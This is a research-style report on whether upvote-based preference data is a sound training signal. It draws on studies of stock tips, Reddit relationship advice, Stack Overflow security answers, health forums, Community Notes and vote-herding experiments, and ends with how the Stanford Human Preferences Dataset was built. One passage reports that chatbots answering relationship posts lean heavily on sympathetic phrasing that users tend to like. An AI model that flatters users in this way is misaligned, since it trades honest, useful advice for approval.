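None of these studies tests whether posts with higher scores are followed by higher returns. Kakhbod and colleagues counted a person's followers, who accumulate over years. Reichenbach and Walther counted posts about a share, but a share can attract many posts that nobody upvotes. Buz and de Melo collected the scores but gave every relevant post equal weight. They note that the forum's default page instead shows visitors the most upvoted posts of the last few days. Their favourable result therefore applies to all the relevant posts taken together, and the posts that readers upvoted could be better or worse.

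Comments come closest to a vote, and the evidence from them is mixed. Before the GameStop squeeze, research posts predicted returns better when commenters agreed with them, according to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, a summary of the article by Bradley and colleagues. This suggests that readers' approval was informative at the time. Wildi found that the number of comments in the first 24 hours did not help predict returns over the next four weeks. But a comment can be an objection or a joke, so counting comments measures attention more than approval.

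A direct test would record each post's score a day after it appeared and compare it with the share's abnormal return from then on. The final score would be unsuitable because people can still vote after the price has moved. Early votes can influence later ones, so even the one-day score would not count independent opinions.

Until someone runs that test, the evidence against upvoted investment advice is indirect. It is strong enough that a developer should not assume the more popular of two share tips is better, especially on a forum that has just had a famous success, but it does not show that the more popular tip is usually worse. It also concerns tips about particular shares, whereas the forum that Askell and colleagues used was about personal finance in general. Readers there might well upvote advice to keep a house deposit in a savings account, which would not qualify as investment advice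 in any of these studies.

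## Is the most upvoted relationship advice bad advice?

Nobody can look up how good a piece of relationship advice turned out to be a year later, the way they can check a stock tip against the share price. Such advice has a large audience. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* compares Reddit's daily readership to the number of people who ever read the newspaper columns "Ask Ann Landers" or "Dear Abby", around a hundred million each. The forum r/relationship_advice has about 2 million visitors a week, according to Pirate Wires' *Is Technology Destroying Marriage?* (2025), and is known for telling almost everyone who asks to break up.

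Top comments on the forum lean towards breaking up. That is a systematic error only if too many of the people who get this advice would do better to stay, and the evidence on that is limited. The one experiment that measured how people fared after a push to break up found that they were happier six months later.

### How far top comments lean towards leaving

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares the forum's advice with that of chatbots. Van Nuenen collected 32,630 posts from October 2025 to January 2026, kept the 11,565 that had a comment of at least 200 characters with a score of at least 5, and took the highest-scoring such comment on each. The length rule leaves out one-line verdicts like "dump him", so the true top comments may lean further toward breaking up. Four inexpensive chatbot models answered the same posts, with no other instructions.

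Van Nuenen measured the lean with two lists of words. Leave words include "break up", "divorce", "dump" and "run". Stay words include "work on", "communicate", "forgive" and "couples therapy". Then

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words)

The ratio measures vocabulary, so a value of 0.58 does not mean that 58 per cent of comments recommended leaving. Van Nuenen separately examined 153 high-consensus posts, in which at least 70 per cent of the qualifying comments used leave-oriented language.

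| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The 0.87 partly reflects how van Nuenen chose those posts, which was for having comments full of leave words. The word lists are also crude, since "You don't have to stay" contains a stay word. But two people read 50 pairs of answers, each a Reddit comment and a chatbot's reply, and in all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which answer favoured leaving more. This makes the direction of the gap believable, though its size is approximate.

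The gap doesn't show which side is wrong. Van Nuenen uses the forum as a baseline for studying chatbots, not as the correct answer. The chatbots have their own bias towards talking things over. They used sympathetic phrases at over 100 times the forum's rate, and users tend to like flattering advice. Stronger models might also answer differently. When van Nuenen asked the same models to reply as a forum commenter would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38 per cent, so the models could give more forum-like advice than they did by default.

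For vote-based preference data, it matters more whether higher-scoring comments favour leaving more than lower-scoring ones on the same post, which Van Nuenen does not report. If both comments in a preference pair say "leave", the vote between them carries no information about whether to leave. The lean towards leaving could come from the people who write comments, the people who vote on them, or both, but only the voters' part would appear in the pairs as a preference for "leave" over "stay".

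George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, did an informal count over a longer period, using AI to find the most upvoted comments on the forum's posts since 2010 and sort them by the kind of advice they gave. According to Pirate Wires, the most common advice was to leave, at roughly half, and it had become more common over the years, as had advice to set boundaries or get therapy. Advice to communicate, compromise or give each other space had declined.

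Two columnists describe what appears to be the same chart of relationship advice. Levkoff, in *Love, Unpacked with Logan*, says it covers 1.1 million comments, more than half of which seem to recommend ending the relationship. James (2025), in *If You Ask A.I. for Marriage Advice*, notes that ending the relationship was already the leading advice in 2010, when it was 10 per cent more common than advice to communicate and about four times as common as advice to compromise.

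The rise since then doesn't show that voters have become harsher, because the posts may have changed too. Some of the forum's users complain about AI-generated posts, written to attract attention, in which one partner behaves monstrously. "Leave" is the sensible answer to a story like that, even if it is made up.

### Agreement follows familiar stories

Commenters agree on a break-up less often than the forum's reputation suggests. Only 1.3 per cent of posts met the 70 per cent threshold for consensus. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 28 per cent of these high-consensus posts but 8 per cent of all posts. Controlling behaviour, infidelity and posts by people already considering a break-up together made up 48 per cent of high-consensus posts and 24 per cent of all posts. Conflicts with family, emotional dependency and cultural differences were 0.2 to 0.4 times as common among high-consensus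 posts as among all posts.

Van Nuenen concludes that the forum's members are most certain when a post fits a script they know well, which is not necessarily when the situation is most severe. In one post, a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending time with his family every weekend. Three of the four models classed it as an everyday problem, such as family conflict, but the top comment began "Girl run!!!" and called guilt-tripping a red flag. Someone who has read thousands of these posts may recognise a controlling man early, or may mistake a stubborn man for a controlling one.

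The figures also fit a simpler explanation. Leaving makes more sense as a response to a controlling partner than to a quarrel with in-laws, so sensible advisers would agree on it more often in the first case. People who are already thinking of leaving also tend to get replies that use words about leaving, whatever the replies recommend. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rate each situation's severity without seeing the comments.

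One of van Nuenen's results comes close to such a rating. All four models independently chose a topic that implies harm for 891 posts. The top comments on those posts had a leave ratio of 0.64, not much above the 0.58 for all posts. The chatbots' average rose slightly more, from about 0.30 to 0.39. If the models' labels are right, the advice voters liked best depended only weakly on whether the post described harm. However, the labels are not very reliable, since all four models agreed on the topic of only 17.8 per cent of posts. Because the same models chose the labels and gave the advice, the comparison may also favour them.

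### Why voters could be wrong together

Voters hear only the poster's side, so a poster who leaves out their own part in the quarrel misleads them all in the same direction.

Readers also don't find out how their advice worked, whereas the football fans who bet against the spread saw the final scores. Van Nuenen points out that readers cannot follow up or check whether the asker has the means to leave, so a commenter who has told hundreds of strangers to leave may never learn what happened to any of them.

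Voters also don't have to live with the results of bad advice. Levkoff contrasts them with friends, who know a person's habits and blind spots and will be around for the consequences. A friend who says "leave him" may have to help with the move, or face the couple at dinner if they make up. Still, having nothing at stake can make advice more honest, because friends may want a couple to stay together for reasons strangers don't have, such as a shared social circle.

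Some readers may visit the forum for entertainment. Pirate Wires likens it to reality television, with clear heroes and villains and commenters who love a firm verdict. In one thread, a 23-year-old man wrote that his girlfriend of two years had anxiety and depression, and he had begun to feel more like her father than her boyfriend. Every comment advised him to break up. That may have been the right advice, but readers who want a satisfying ending have a reason to upvote it even if it was wrong.

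Van Nuenen's word counts give this explanation some support. The certainty ratio, which compares emphatic words such as "definitely" with hedges such as "maybe", was 0.42 for top comments and 0.15 to 0.28 for the chatbots. But a ratio below one half means that hedges were still more common than emphatic words, so the typical top comment is less blunt than the ones journalists quote.

### Some posters should probably leave

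Contented couples have little reason to ask strangers for help. A sister forum, r/relationships, is for people with "specific and personal relationship quandaries", according to PsyPost's *Men discuss heartache on Reddit's relationship forum more than women, study finds* (2022). Advice to break up could therefore be right far more often for people who post on such a forum than for couples in general.

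How often top comments recommend leaving doesn't show how often they are right. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who post should leave, and top comments recommend leaving to 60 of the 100. The comments could be right for everyone, or they could be wrong for 80 people if they recommend leaving to all 40 who should stay and staying to 40 of the 60 who should leave.

In cases of abuse, the forum's advice can look much better than a language model's. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top comment, with a score of 247, called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and mentioned couples counselling. Van Nuenen argues that commenters have built up practical knowledge of coercive control, and that asking someone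 in this position to consider her partner's point of view repeats the pattern she is trying to escape.

But clear cases of harm can't explain the whole lean towards leaving. The 891 posts that all four models labelled as harmful make up about 8 per cent of the total, and their leave ratio is close to that of the rest, so removing them would barely change the overall ratio. Advice that suits the forum's posters could also be too drastic for a chatbot's users if the users' problems are milder on average.

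### What happened after a coin toss

Random assignment makes it possible to compare leaving with staying, at least for groups of people, and *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) used coin tosses to do it. In 2013 Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. In 1,686 of the tosses, the question was whether to break up. Levitt encouraged people to follow the result and surveyed them two and six months later.

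Many ignored the coin. After six months, people who had tossed "break up" were 15.7 percentage points more likely to have broken up than those who had tossed "stay". Chance had decided who was in which group, so any difference in their average happiness should come from those extra break-ups. The basic calculation is

effect of breaking up = (H₁ − H₀) / (B₁ − B₀)

H₁ and H₀ are the average happiness of people who tossed "break up" and "stay", and B₁ and B₀ are the proportions of each group who broke up. The method assumes that the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did.

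Levitt's estimate for six months was a gain of 2.70 points on a ten-point scale. Since B₁ − B₀ was 0.157, the "break up" group as a whole was only about 0.42 points happier. The formula attributes that entire difference to the people whose decision the coin changed. The standard error was 1.26, so the plausible range is about 0.2 to 5.2 points. At two months the estimate was 0.64 with a standard error of 0.82, indistinguishable from no effect.

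One reason for caution is that Levitt tested 20 decisions separately. At six months, two of them, breaking up and quitting a job, had a statistically significant effect on happiness, and chance alone would produce about one such result. However, people who broke up because of the coin toss were also more likely to say at two months that they had made the right decision, and at six months that they were better off than before.

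Many participants also dropped out. In Levitt's 2016 draft, responses about breaking up fell from 917 at two months to 573 at six, partly because the study ended before some people were due their second survey. The results would be too favourable if happy people who had tossed "change" were especially likely to respond. Levitt checked for this bias across major decisions as a whole, using reports from friends participants had named in advance, and found no sign of it.

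Levitt suggests that people are too cautious about big changes. If so, a forum that tends to recommend leaving might help some of them. But the estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, not to someone who hadn't considered leaving until strangers suggested it. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, Levitt's economics series. The surveys also measured only the happiness of the person who tossed the coin, not that of the partner or any children.

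The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what a relationship is like. Readers' advice should be better than a coin toss if they can tell a bad relationship from a good one, but it could be worse if a one-sided account has misled them.

### Judging the advice itself

In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the raters who preferred chatbots' self-discipline advice to the top Reddit comment also judged a second comment from each thread, one at the 90th percentile by score. This time the ratings agreed with the votes. On average, the 161 raters marked the top comment higher than the 90th-percentile comment on all six questions, which covered matters such as likely effectiveness, clarity and fit with the asker's situation. A preference pair makes the same kind of comparison, and this one was fairly demanding because readers had liked both comments. However, the researchers planned statistical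 tests only for comparisons involving a chatbot, so the difference between the two comments is less certain.

The raters qualified as experts just by reporting a job in a suitable field, such as human resources or nutrition. They did not have to show any skill in advising people on self-discipline. Each rater judged the replies to two posts and earned 8 dollars an hour.

The raters may also share the voters' tastes. In a follow-up with 49 raters, a language model revised top comments in two ways. One version followed suggestions from the first group of raters and averaged 120 words. For the other, which averaged 317 words, the model looked for gaps itself. The 49 raters ranked both versions alongside two edited chatbot replies, putting the long version first overall and the short one last. The extra words may have contained useful advice, but the ranking would look the same if raters simply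 liked longer answers.

Self-discipline is probably also an easier subject for strangers to advise on than relationships, because askers mostly describe their own habits and no partner's side of the story is missing. Kumar and colleagues excluded distressing posts and measured what raters thought of the advice, not how it worked for people who followed it. They caution that the results may not extend to relationships.

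*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) is a benchmark that grades chatbot advice without taking a position on whether a couple should stay together. In one test case, someone who has fought with their partner every day for six months, and has two children with them, asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. A good answer has to compare the two options and give criteria for choosing, such as whether there is abuse or contempt, whether both partners are willing to try therapy, and how the children would be affected. An answer that says only the asker can decide fails, even if it sounds respectful.

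An upvoted "leave him" with no reasons would also fail this standard. But the standard favours helping people decide for themselves over telling them what to do, and a plain instruction may be better for someone in danger.

There is good evidence that the advice skews towards leaving, but nobody has shown that this harms the people who ask. If a developer tried to remove the skew by favouring "stay" answers in every case, they would weaken the forum's advice where it seems most valuable, as with the woman whose husband timed her shopping.

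## Where answers can be checked, do votes pick the right one?

Questions about programming, health and general knowledge often have answers that can be checked, unlike most questions about relationships, so researchers can compare what voters preferred with what was right. Many studies record only how much wrong information a forum contains, which doesn't show whether its voters prefer right answers to wrong ones. The few that record both votes and correctness find anything from no relation between them to a clear but imperfect one.

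### Code that works and code that is safe

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, readers vote on answers and the asker can mark one as accepted. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared votes and acceptance with the security of the code. They collected answers that used Java's security functions, kept code that appeared more than once in similar form, and labelled it by hand against published criteria. An answer counted as insecure if, for example, it used an encryption method that attackers can break. Of 1,429 answers, 644 were insecure.

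The votes carried no detectable information about security. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones (14 against 5), but a few very popular answers can skew an average. When the researchers compared the answers' ranks instead, they found no significant difference (p = 0.97). Of the answers that askers accepted, 55 per cent were secure, the same proportion as in the whole sample.

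Answers about SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt a connection and confirm that the server is genuine, had the worst results, with 355 of 505 insecure. Many told the program to trust every server, which removes the programmer's error message by turning off the check. Fischer and colleagues think people voted for this code because it was simple and fixed their connection problems. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers in the largest group of near-identical insecure answers. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, and six had comments about the danger.

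The comparison is limited because the secure and insecure answers often responded to different questions, whereas a preference pair compares two answers to the same question. Pages with insecure answers also had about twice as many views, which gave those answers more chances to collect votes. Some labels also depend on hindsight, because people recommended certain methods before their weaknesses were widely known.

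*GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (Licorish, Woodford and colleagues, 2025) used a broader measure of quality, running automatic checkers on 50,717 pieces of Java code from 2014 to 2016 and counting violations of programming rules. Higher-scoring answers had slightly fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.09 for reliability and −0.13 for readability. Ignoring ties, a correlation of −0.13 means that the higher-scoring of two random answers has fewer readability violations about 56.5 per cent of the time. Length may explain part of this advantage, since longer code had many more violations and slightly lower scores. Whether an answer was accepted had almost no correlation with its violations. The checkers can't tell whether code solves the asker's problem, so the study doesn't show whether votes identify code that works.

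Serious errors may also be too rare to decide most votes. *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026), which studied content, not votes, found that 4.5 per cent of the Python and 0.5 per cent of the JavaScript it could analyse was prone to errors. If both answers in a pair are sound, voters must be choosing on other grounds.

Some of those grounds are hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict human judgments of texts, including votes on Stack Overflow and its sister site for mathematics. Some models used only criteria that a program could check or a person could state, while others also learned directly from the texts. In programming and mathematics, these criteria missed 8 to 28 per cent of the preference, depending on the task. The share they captured isn't all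 correctness, because the criteria could include surface features such as length.

A high score and an accepted mark are not independent opinions either. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a finding by Gantayat and colleagues that once an asker accepts an answer, readers vote for it over alternatives that had been scoring as well or better.

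### Answers that go out of date

An answer that was right when people voted for it can be wrong a few years later. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that readers seemed to consider obsolete. They checked a sample by hand and confirmed that 75 per cent were obsolete. Askers had accepted 44 per cent of the flagged answers, and the researchers found no case of an asker later moving the accepted mark to a newer answer. In a sample of 669 confirmed obsolete answers, users had updated only 20.5 per cent.

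Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse scores, but an outdated answer keeps the upvotes it earned when it was right. Readers flagged 58 per cent of the obsolete answers within a day of posting, so these had probably been obsolete from the start rather than become so with age. Obsolete answers aren't always wrong, since 64 per cent of the confirmed cases still worked for people with older software.

Other errors take longer to notice. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) describes a bug in an August 2014 answer that nobody discovered until July 2015, and flawed code in an answer with more than a thousand votes. It also cites a finding that authors or other users edit only 4.6 per cent of answers after someone comments. Edits of any kind are more common. *Do Stack Overflow Answer Edits Occur Beyond Java?* (2026) reports that people had edited 41 per cent of accepted answers about Python, 39 per cent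 about JavaScript and 16 per cent about Java. Many edits are unrelated to errors, but any votes cast before an edit were for an earlier version of the answer.

### Health forums

Dangerous advice is less common on health forums than their reputation suggests. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) asked eight doctors and nine other people to rate 25 discussions of HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on Reddit and two other sites. The raters judged whether the information was accurate and complete, whether the replies were sensible, and how the asker would probably respond. Of 78 complete ratings, 63 fell in the top two of four bands. Raters found very inaccurate information in only 4 of 79 assessments, and advice that might lead someone to put their health at risk in 3.

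The raters judged whole discussions, and the study did not measure votes. A discussion can be sound even if some of its comments are not. In one discussion, a parent asked about deliberately exposing a five-month-old baby to chickenpox. Some commenters saw little harm in it and others called it dangerous, and the parent concluded that the best age to catch the disease was between two and six. A preference pair would include only two of those replies, possibly without the one that corrected them.

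More recent studies of content had similar results. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) used a language model to label posts on Reddit's cancer forums. In each of the busiest forums, the model confidently labelled at most 2.18 per cent of posts as misinformation. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, four psychiatrists rated 25 posts from a Polish forum about drugs. The average rating was 35.67 on a scale from 13 to 65, a little below the midpoint. Neither result shows which posts readers preferred.

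Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the votes in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They took 300 Reddit posts in which someone had shared a photograph of a skin problem and asked for a diagnosis. For each post, they found the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis, and three dermatologists made their own. In 31 per cent of cases, the comment's diagnosis matched none of the dermatologists' diagnoses.

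That is not quite an error rate, because all three dermatologists agreed with one another on only 52 per cent of the posts. They worked from patients' own photographs and brief descriptions, and recommended seeing a dermatologist in person 89 per cent of the time. They could also see the comment while diagnosing, which might have made them more likely to agree with it. On average they rated the comments' accuracy at 3.28 out of 5. The study did not include less popular comments, so we don't know whether voters passed over a better diagnosis.

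Voters are most likely to share an error on a forum that attracts people who already believe it. *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* (Sager, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes a program built to detect misinformation about tanning and essential oils. To train it, the researchers treated everything on forums about those topics as misinformation, after two medical students had read more than 350 posts. The study therefore can't give an error rate for those forums, and it didn't measure votes. But people who join a tanning forum probably like tanning, so a post that plays down the risk of skin cancer would meet few sceptics there, however many members voted.

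### Factual claims and common misconceptions

The best evidence that votes can track accuracy comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X displays only the notes that pass. (It doesn't use a simple majority: a note generally needs support from people who usually disagree.)

*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, a chatbot on X, to verify. Contributors had written critical notes on 25.4 per cent of the posts that Grok judged false and 10 per cent of those it judged true. Among posts with critical notes, 27.5 per cent of the false ones and 15.5 per cent of the true ones had one on display. Raters therefore favoured critical notes on false posts over those on true posts, although most false posts never got a visible correction. These comparisons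 rely on Grok's verdicts, and if Grok took existing notes into account, they would overstate how far it and the raters agreed.

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied 634 health notes that raters had found helpful and 634 that they had found unhelpful. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked whether each note cited relevant evidence and represented it faithfully. Seventy-five per cent of the helpful notes passed, as did 44 per cent of the unhelpful ones.

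These figures allow a rough estimate for preference pairs. If someone paired helpful and unhelpful notes at random, exactly one note would pass in about 53 per cent of pairs. Raters would prefer the passing note in 79 per cent of those pairs, so votes would be a useful guide to accuracy but would favour the failing note about one time in five. A note can fail the check without being false, though. One note that raters found helpful disputed a made-up warning about COVID-19 vaccines but cited a page that didn't mention the vaccines.

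Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward fluent writing over accuracy, but their evidence is indirect. They examined 89 notes that raters had approved despite errors, and found unsupported claims, misread sources and overgeneralisation. The raters missed these problems, but the researchers didn't test whether good writing was the reason.

When a misconception is common, such as the belief that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, the popular answer is wrong. In the quizzes that Simoiu and Koriat ran, majorities got some factual questions wrong. But forum voters read the answers before choosing, and a good explanation of why a belief is false may change their minds, so quiz results may exaggerate how often voters would prefer a misconception to its correction. Still, somebody who feels sure of the popular answer has little reason to check it.

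### What helps voters catch errors

Votes should track correctness better when errors show up quickly, voters can test an answer, many voters know the subject, and moderators demand sources. The table compares domains on these features. Its entries are judgments based on the research so far, not measurements.

| Type of answer | How fast errors show | Can voters test it? | Knowledgeable voters | Do moderators demand sources? |
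|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that should run | Often within minutes | Yes, by running it | Many | Rarely |
| Code that should be secure | Perhaps only after an attack | Only with expertise | Few | Rarely |
| Health advice on Reddit | Days to years | Rarely | A minority | Depends on the forum |
| Factual notes on X | At once, if someone checks | Yes, by reading the source | Varies | Notes normally cite one |
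| Share tips | Months to years | Not when they vote | A minority | Rarely, though Seeking Alpha has editors |
| Relationship advice | Often never | No | Unknown | No |

The number of knowledgeable voters is the hardest to estimate, because votes are anonymous. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, found that medical professionals wrote about 12 per cent of the comments on the Reddit forum r/medical_advice. Nurses wrote more than half of those comments and physicians wrote a fifth. The proportion of professionals among voters could be quite different. Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not help much. On Stack Overflow, 34 per cent of the security answers by users with very high reputations were insecure, perhaps because those users had earned their reputations in other areas of programming.

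Moderation helps only if it covers honest mistakes. Users of the two skin forums were asked to report harmful advice, but under the rules, "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported". Requiring sources also has limits, because raters on X approved notes that the cited sources didn't support.

Testing an answer can even mislead voters if they test the wrong thing. A programmer who copies the code that trusts every server will see within a minute that the connection works, which is a good reason to upvote it, but won't see that an attacker could now read the traffic.

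## What happens when an upvote becomes a training label?

Readers upvote comments for many reasons, but a preference pair keeps only the result. For a single Reddit comment,

net score = 1 + v · (u − d)

Here v is the number of people who saw the comment, u is the share of them who upvoted it, and d is the share who downvoted it. The comment's approval rate is u − d. Quality raises the approval rate, but so do humour, agreement with what readers already believe, and the votes already on display. The approval rate also depends on which forum members voted. The number of viewers depends on when someone posted the comment and where the site displayed it.

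Priestley and Mesoudi (2015), in *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?*, asked 489 Reddit users to rate, from 1 to 5, how much various considerations influenced their votes. Wanting other people to see the comment averaged 4.27, keeping to the forum's rules 3.71, disagreement 2.69, and the votes a comment already had 1.66. People who said they upvoted jokes also tended to say they upvoted comments they agreed or sympathised with.

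The survey covered 29 reasons for voting, which the researchers had collected from threads where Reddit users discussed the subject. None of them is that a comment is correct, and the closest is that it "sounds intelligent". The survey was about Reddit in general, including its jokes and pictures, so people on an advice forum may care more about accuracy. The low rating for other people's votes is also doubtful, because voters may not notice how those votes influence them. Experiments have found that this influence can be considerable.

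### The effect of one early vote

A comment that gets many upvotes early and many more later may simply be good. To separate quality from herding, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly changed the early votes on 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. Each comment received one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or neither.

The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it. On average, these comments' final scores were 25 per cent higher. Artificial downvotes attracted both further downvotes and upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. The site listed comments by time, not score, so the extra upvote did not move a comment up the page.

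Comments with altered scores received more votes overall, so higher turnout explains part of the effect. But Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that the artificial votes attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, which suggests that some people's opinions changed.

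MIT News reports herding on upvotes for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but none for economics, information technology, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, so it is hard to predict which advice forums would show herding.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself and got almost the opposite result for comments. One random upvote had no clear effect on a comment's average final score, while one random downvote lowered it by 37.4 per cent. For posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11 per cent and a downvote lowered it by 5 per cent. Reddit ranks comments by their votes and by default shows only the top 200, so in a long thread a single downvote may be enough to hide a comment. If this explains the lower scores, the downvote mostly reduced the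 number of viewers and did not change anyone's opinion. The researchers could not check this because they did not record each comment's position on the page.

Effects of this size would reverse some preference pairs, but not most of those with a large gap in scores. A 25 per cent boost raises a score of 20 to 25, enough to beat a comment with 22 but not one with 40. Close scores are common because the typical Reddit comment gets few votes or none. The effects also vary a lot around the averages, and an early vote that usually does nothing may occasionally decide which comment ends up at the top.

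### Eight versions of the same music chart

A forum thread happens only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone with different early votes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same popularity contest several times. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

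The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In eight of them, called worlds, visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Visitors in the ninth group saw no counts, so they chose independently. Every song started with zero downloads in each group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random grid. In the second, the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded, as a forum does with comments.

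The results in the table come from a reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get equal numbers of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. The last column shows how much a song's share of downloads typically differed between two groups of visitors.

| Experiment | Could visitors see download counts? | Inequality | Difference in a song's share |
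|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random grid) | No | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| 1 (random grid) | Yes | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| 2 (ranked list) | No | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| 2 (ranked list) | Yes | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1 per cent, so a difference of 1.3 points is large. The visitors and songs were alike in every world, so the extra variation must have come from chance in the early downloads. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. If a forum works the same way, votes should separate excellent comments from terrible ones fairly well but be much less reliable for the many pairs in between.

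Krumme and colleagues argue that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In their model, a visitor picks a song according to its title, its place on the page and its download count, then downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song. Simulations of this model came close to the real market's inequality and unpredictability. If they are right, social influence in the music market worked mostly by changing which songs people heard. On the news site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, it seems to have changed opinions as well, perhaps because readers there voted directly on other people's views.

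The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently, which is reasonable for music. Removing all effects of herding and exposure from a forum's votes on advice would only show what its readers prefer when nobody influences them. Those readers could still be wrong, like the football fans who kept betting on favourites.

### Counting votes per viewer

Suppose that in the thread about the house deposit, answer A recommends buying the shares and answer B recommends the savings account. A is near the top, where 1,000 people see it and 50 upvote it. B is far down the page, where 100 people see it and 20 upvote it. Nobody downvotes either. A wins by 50 upvotes to 20, but its approval rate is 5 per cent and B's is 20 per cent. That gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

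One correction is to divide each answer's upvotes by the chance that a visitor saw it. A's chance was one half and B's was one in twenty:

A: 50 / 0.5 = 100

B: 20 / 0.05 = 400

Dividing an answer's upvotes by the chance that a visitor saw it gives an estimate of how many upvotes it would have received if all 2,000 visitors had seen it. The correction reverses the label, but each upvote for B now counts as 20, so a few careless votes matter much more. The correction also assumes that the people who saw B were typical. Someone who reads that far down a thread may be unusually patient, or unhappy with the answers at the top. If some readers upvoted A because it already had 40 upvotes, the correction doesn't remove those votes.

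The bigger difficulty is finding out which comments each voter saw. A developer who has only comments and scores must estimate the chance that a comment was seen from its position, but good comments tend to rise, so position also reflects quality. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) addressed this with an experiment modelled on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Moving an answer up even slightly could make people up to 30 per cent more likely to choose it than if the order were random. Votes fell with position in much the same way in the experiment, where the order was arbitrary, as on Stack Exchange, where better answers should be higher up. This suggests that position itself explains much of the voting on Stack Exchange.

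Without an experiment, the causes are hard to separate. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), an earlier study of Stack Exchange, reports that it could not fully distinguish voters' shortcuts from the quality of the answers. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) used instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that affects, for example, an answer's early votes and is connected to its later votes only through them. The coin toss played this role in Levitt's study of break-ups. Compared with this method, ordinary regression overestimated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and underestimated that of position by a factor of up to 1.9. A developer who relied on ordinary regression would therefore correct too much for herding and too little for exposure.

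### Building the Stanford dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset uses a simpler correction, based on when people posted their comments. Its makers built it in five steps.

1. They chose 18 Reddit forums with at least 100,000 subscribers each, where people ask questions and value helpful answers. The answers also had to have some objective basis and not rest entirely on personal experience.
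2. In each forum they took the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find similar ones, for up to 7,500 posts per forum.
3. They kept unedited text posts with a score of at least 10, written before 2023, and left out adult content.
4. They collected up to 50 comments per post and kept those with a score of at least 2, which means at least one upvote. They excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question.
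5. They paired comments on the same post, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and kept the pair only if it passed a rule about posting times.

The resulting dataset has 385,563 pairs. A forum for engineers supplied the most, 62,888, and two forums about cooking and baking supplied a quarter of the total. None of the 18 forums covers investing or relationships, so the dataset can't directly show whether votes mislead a model on those topics. The closest forums cover legal, medical and workplace questions.

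The Stanford page gives two incompatible versions of the timing rule. Its list of selection criteria requires that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other one, but its introduction has the preferred comment coming later. The definitions of the data fields support the introduction. One field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative, so the preferred comment is the later one, apart from any ties. Only this version makes sense as a correction for exposure, because an earlier comment has had more time to collect votes.

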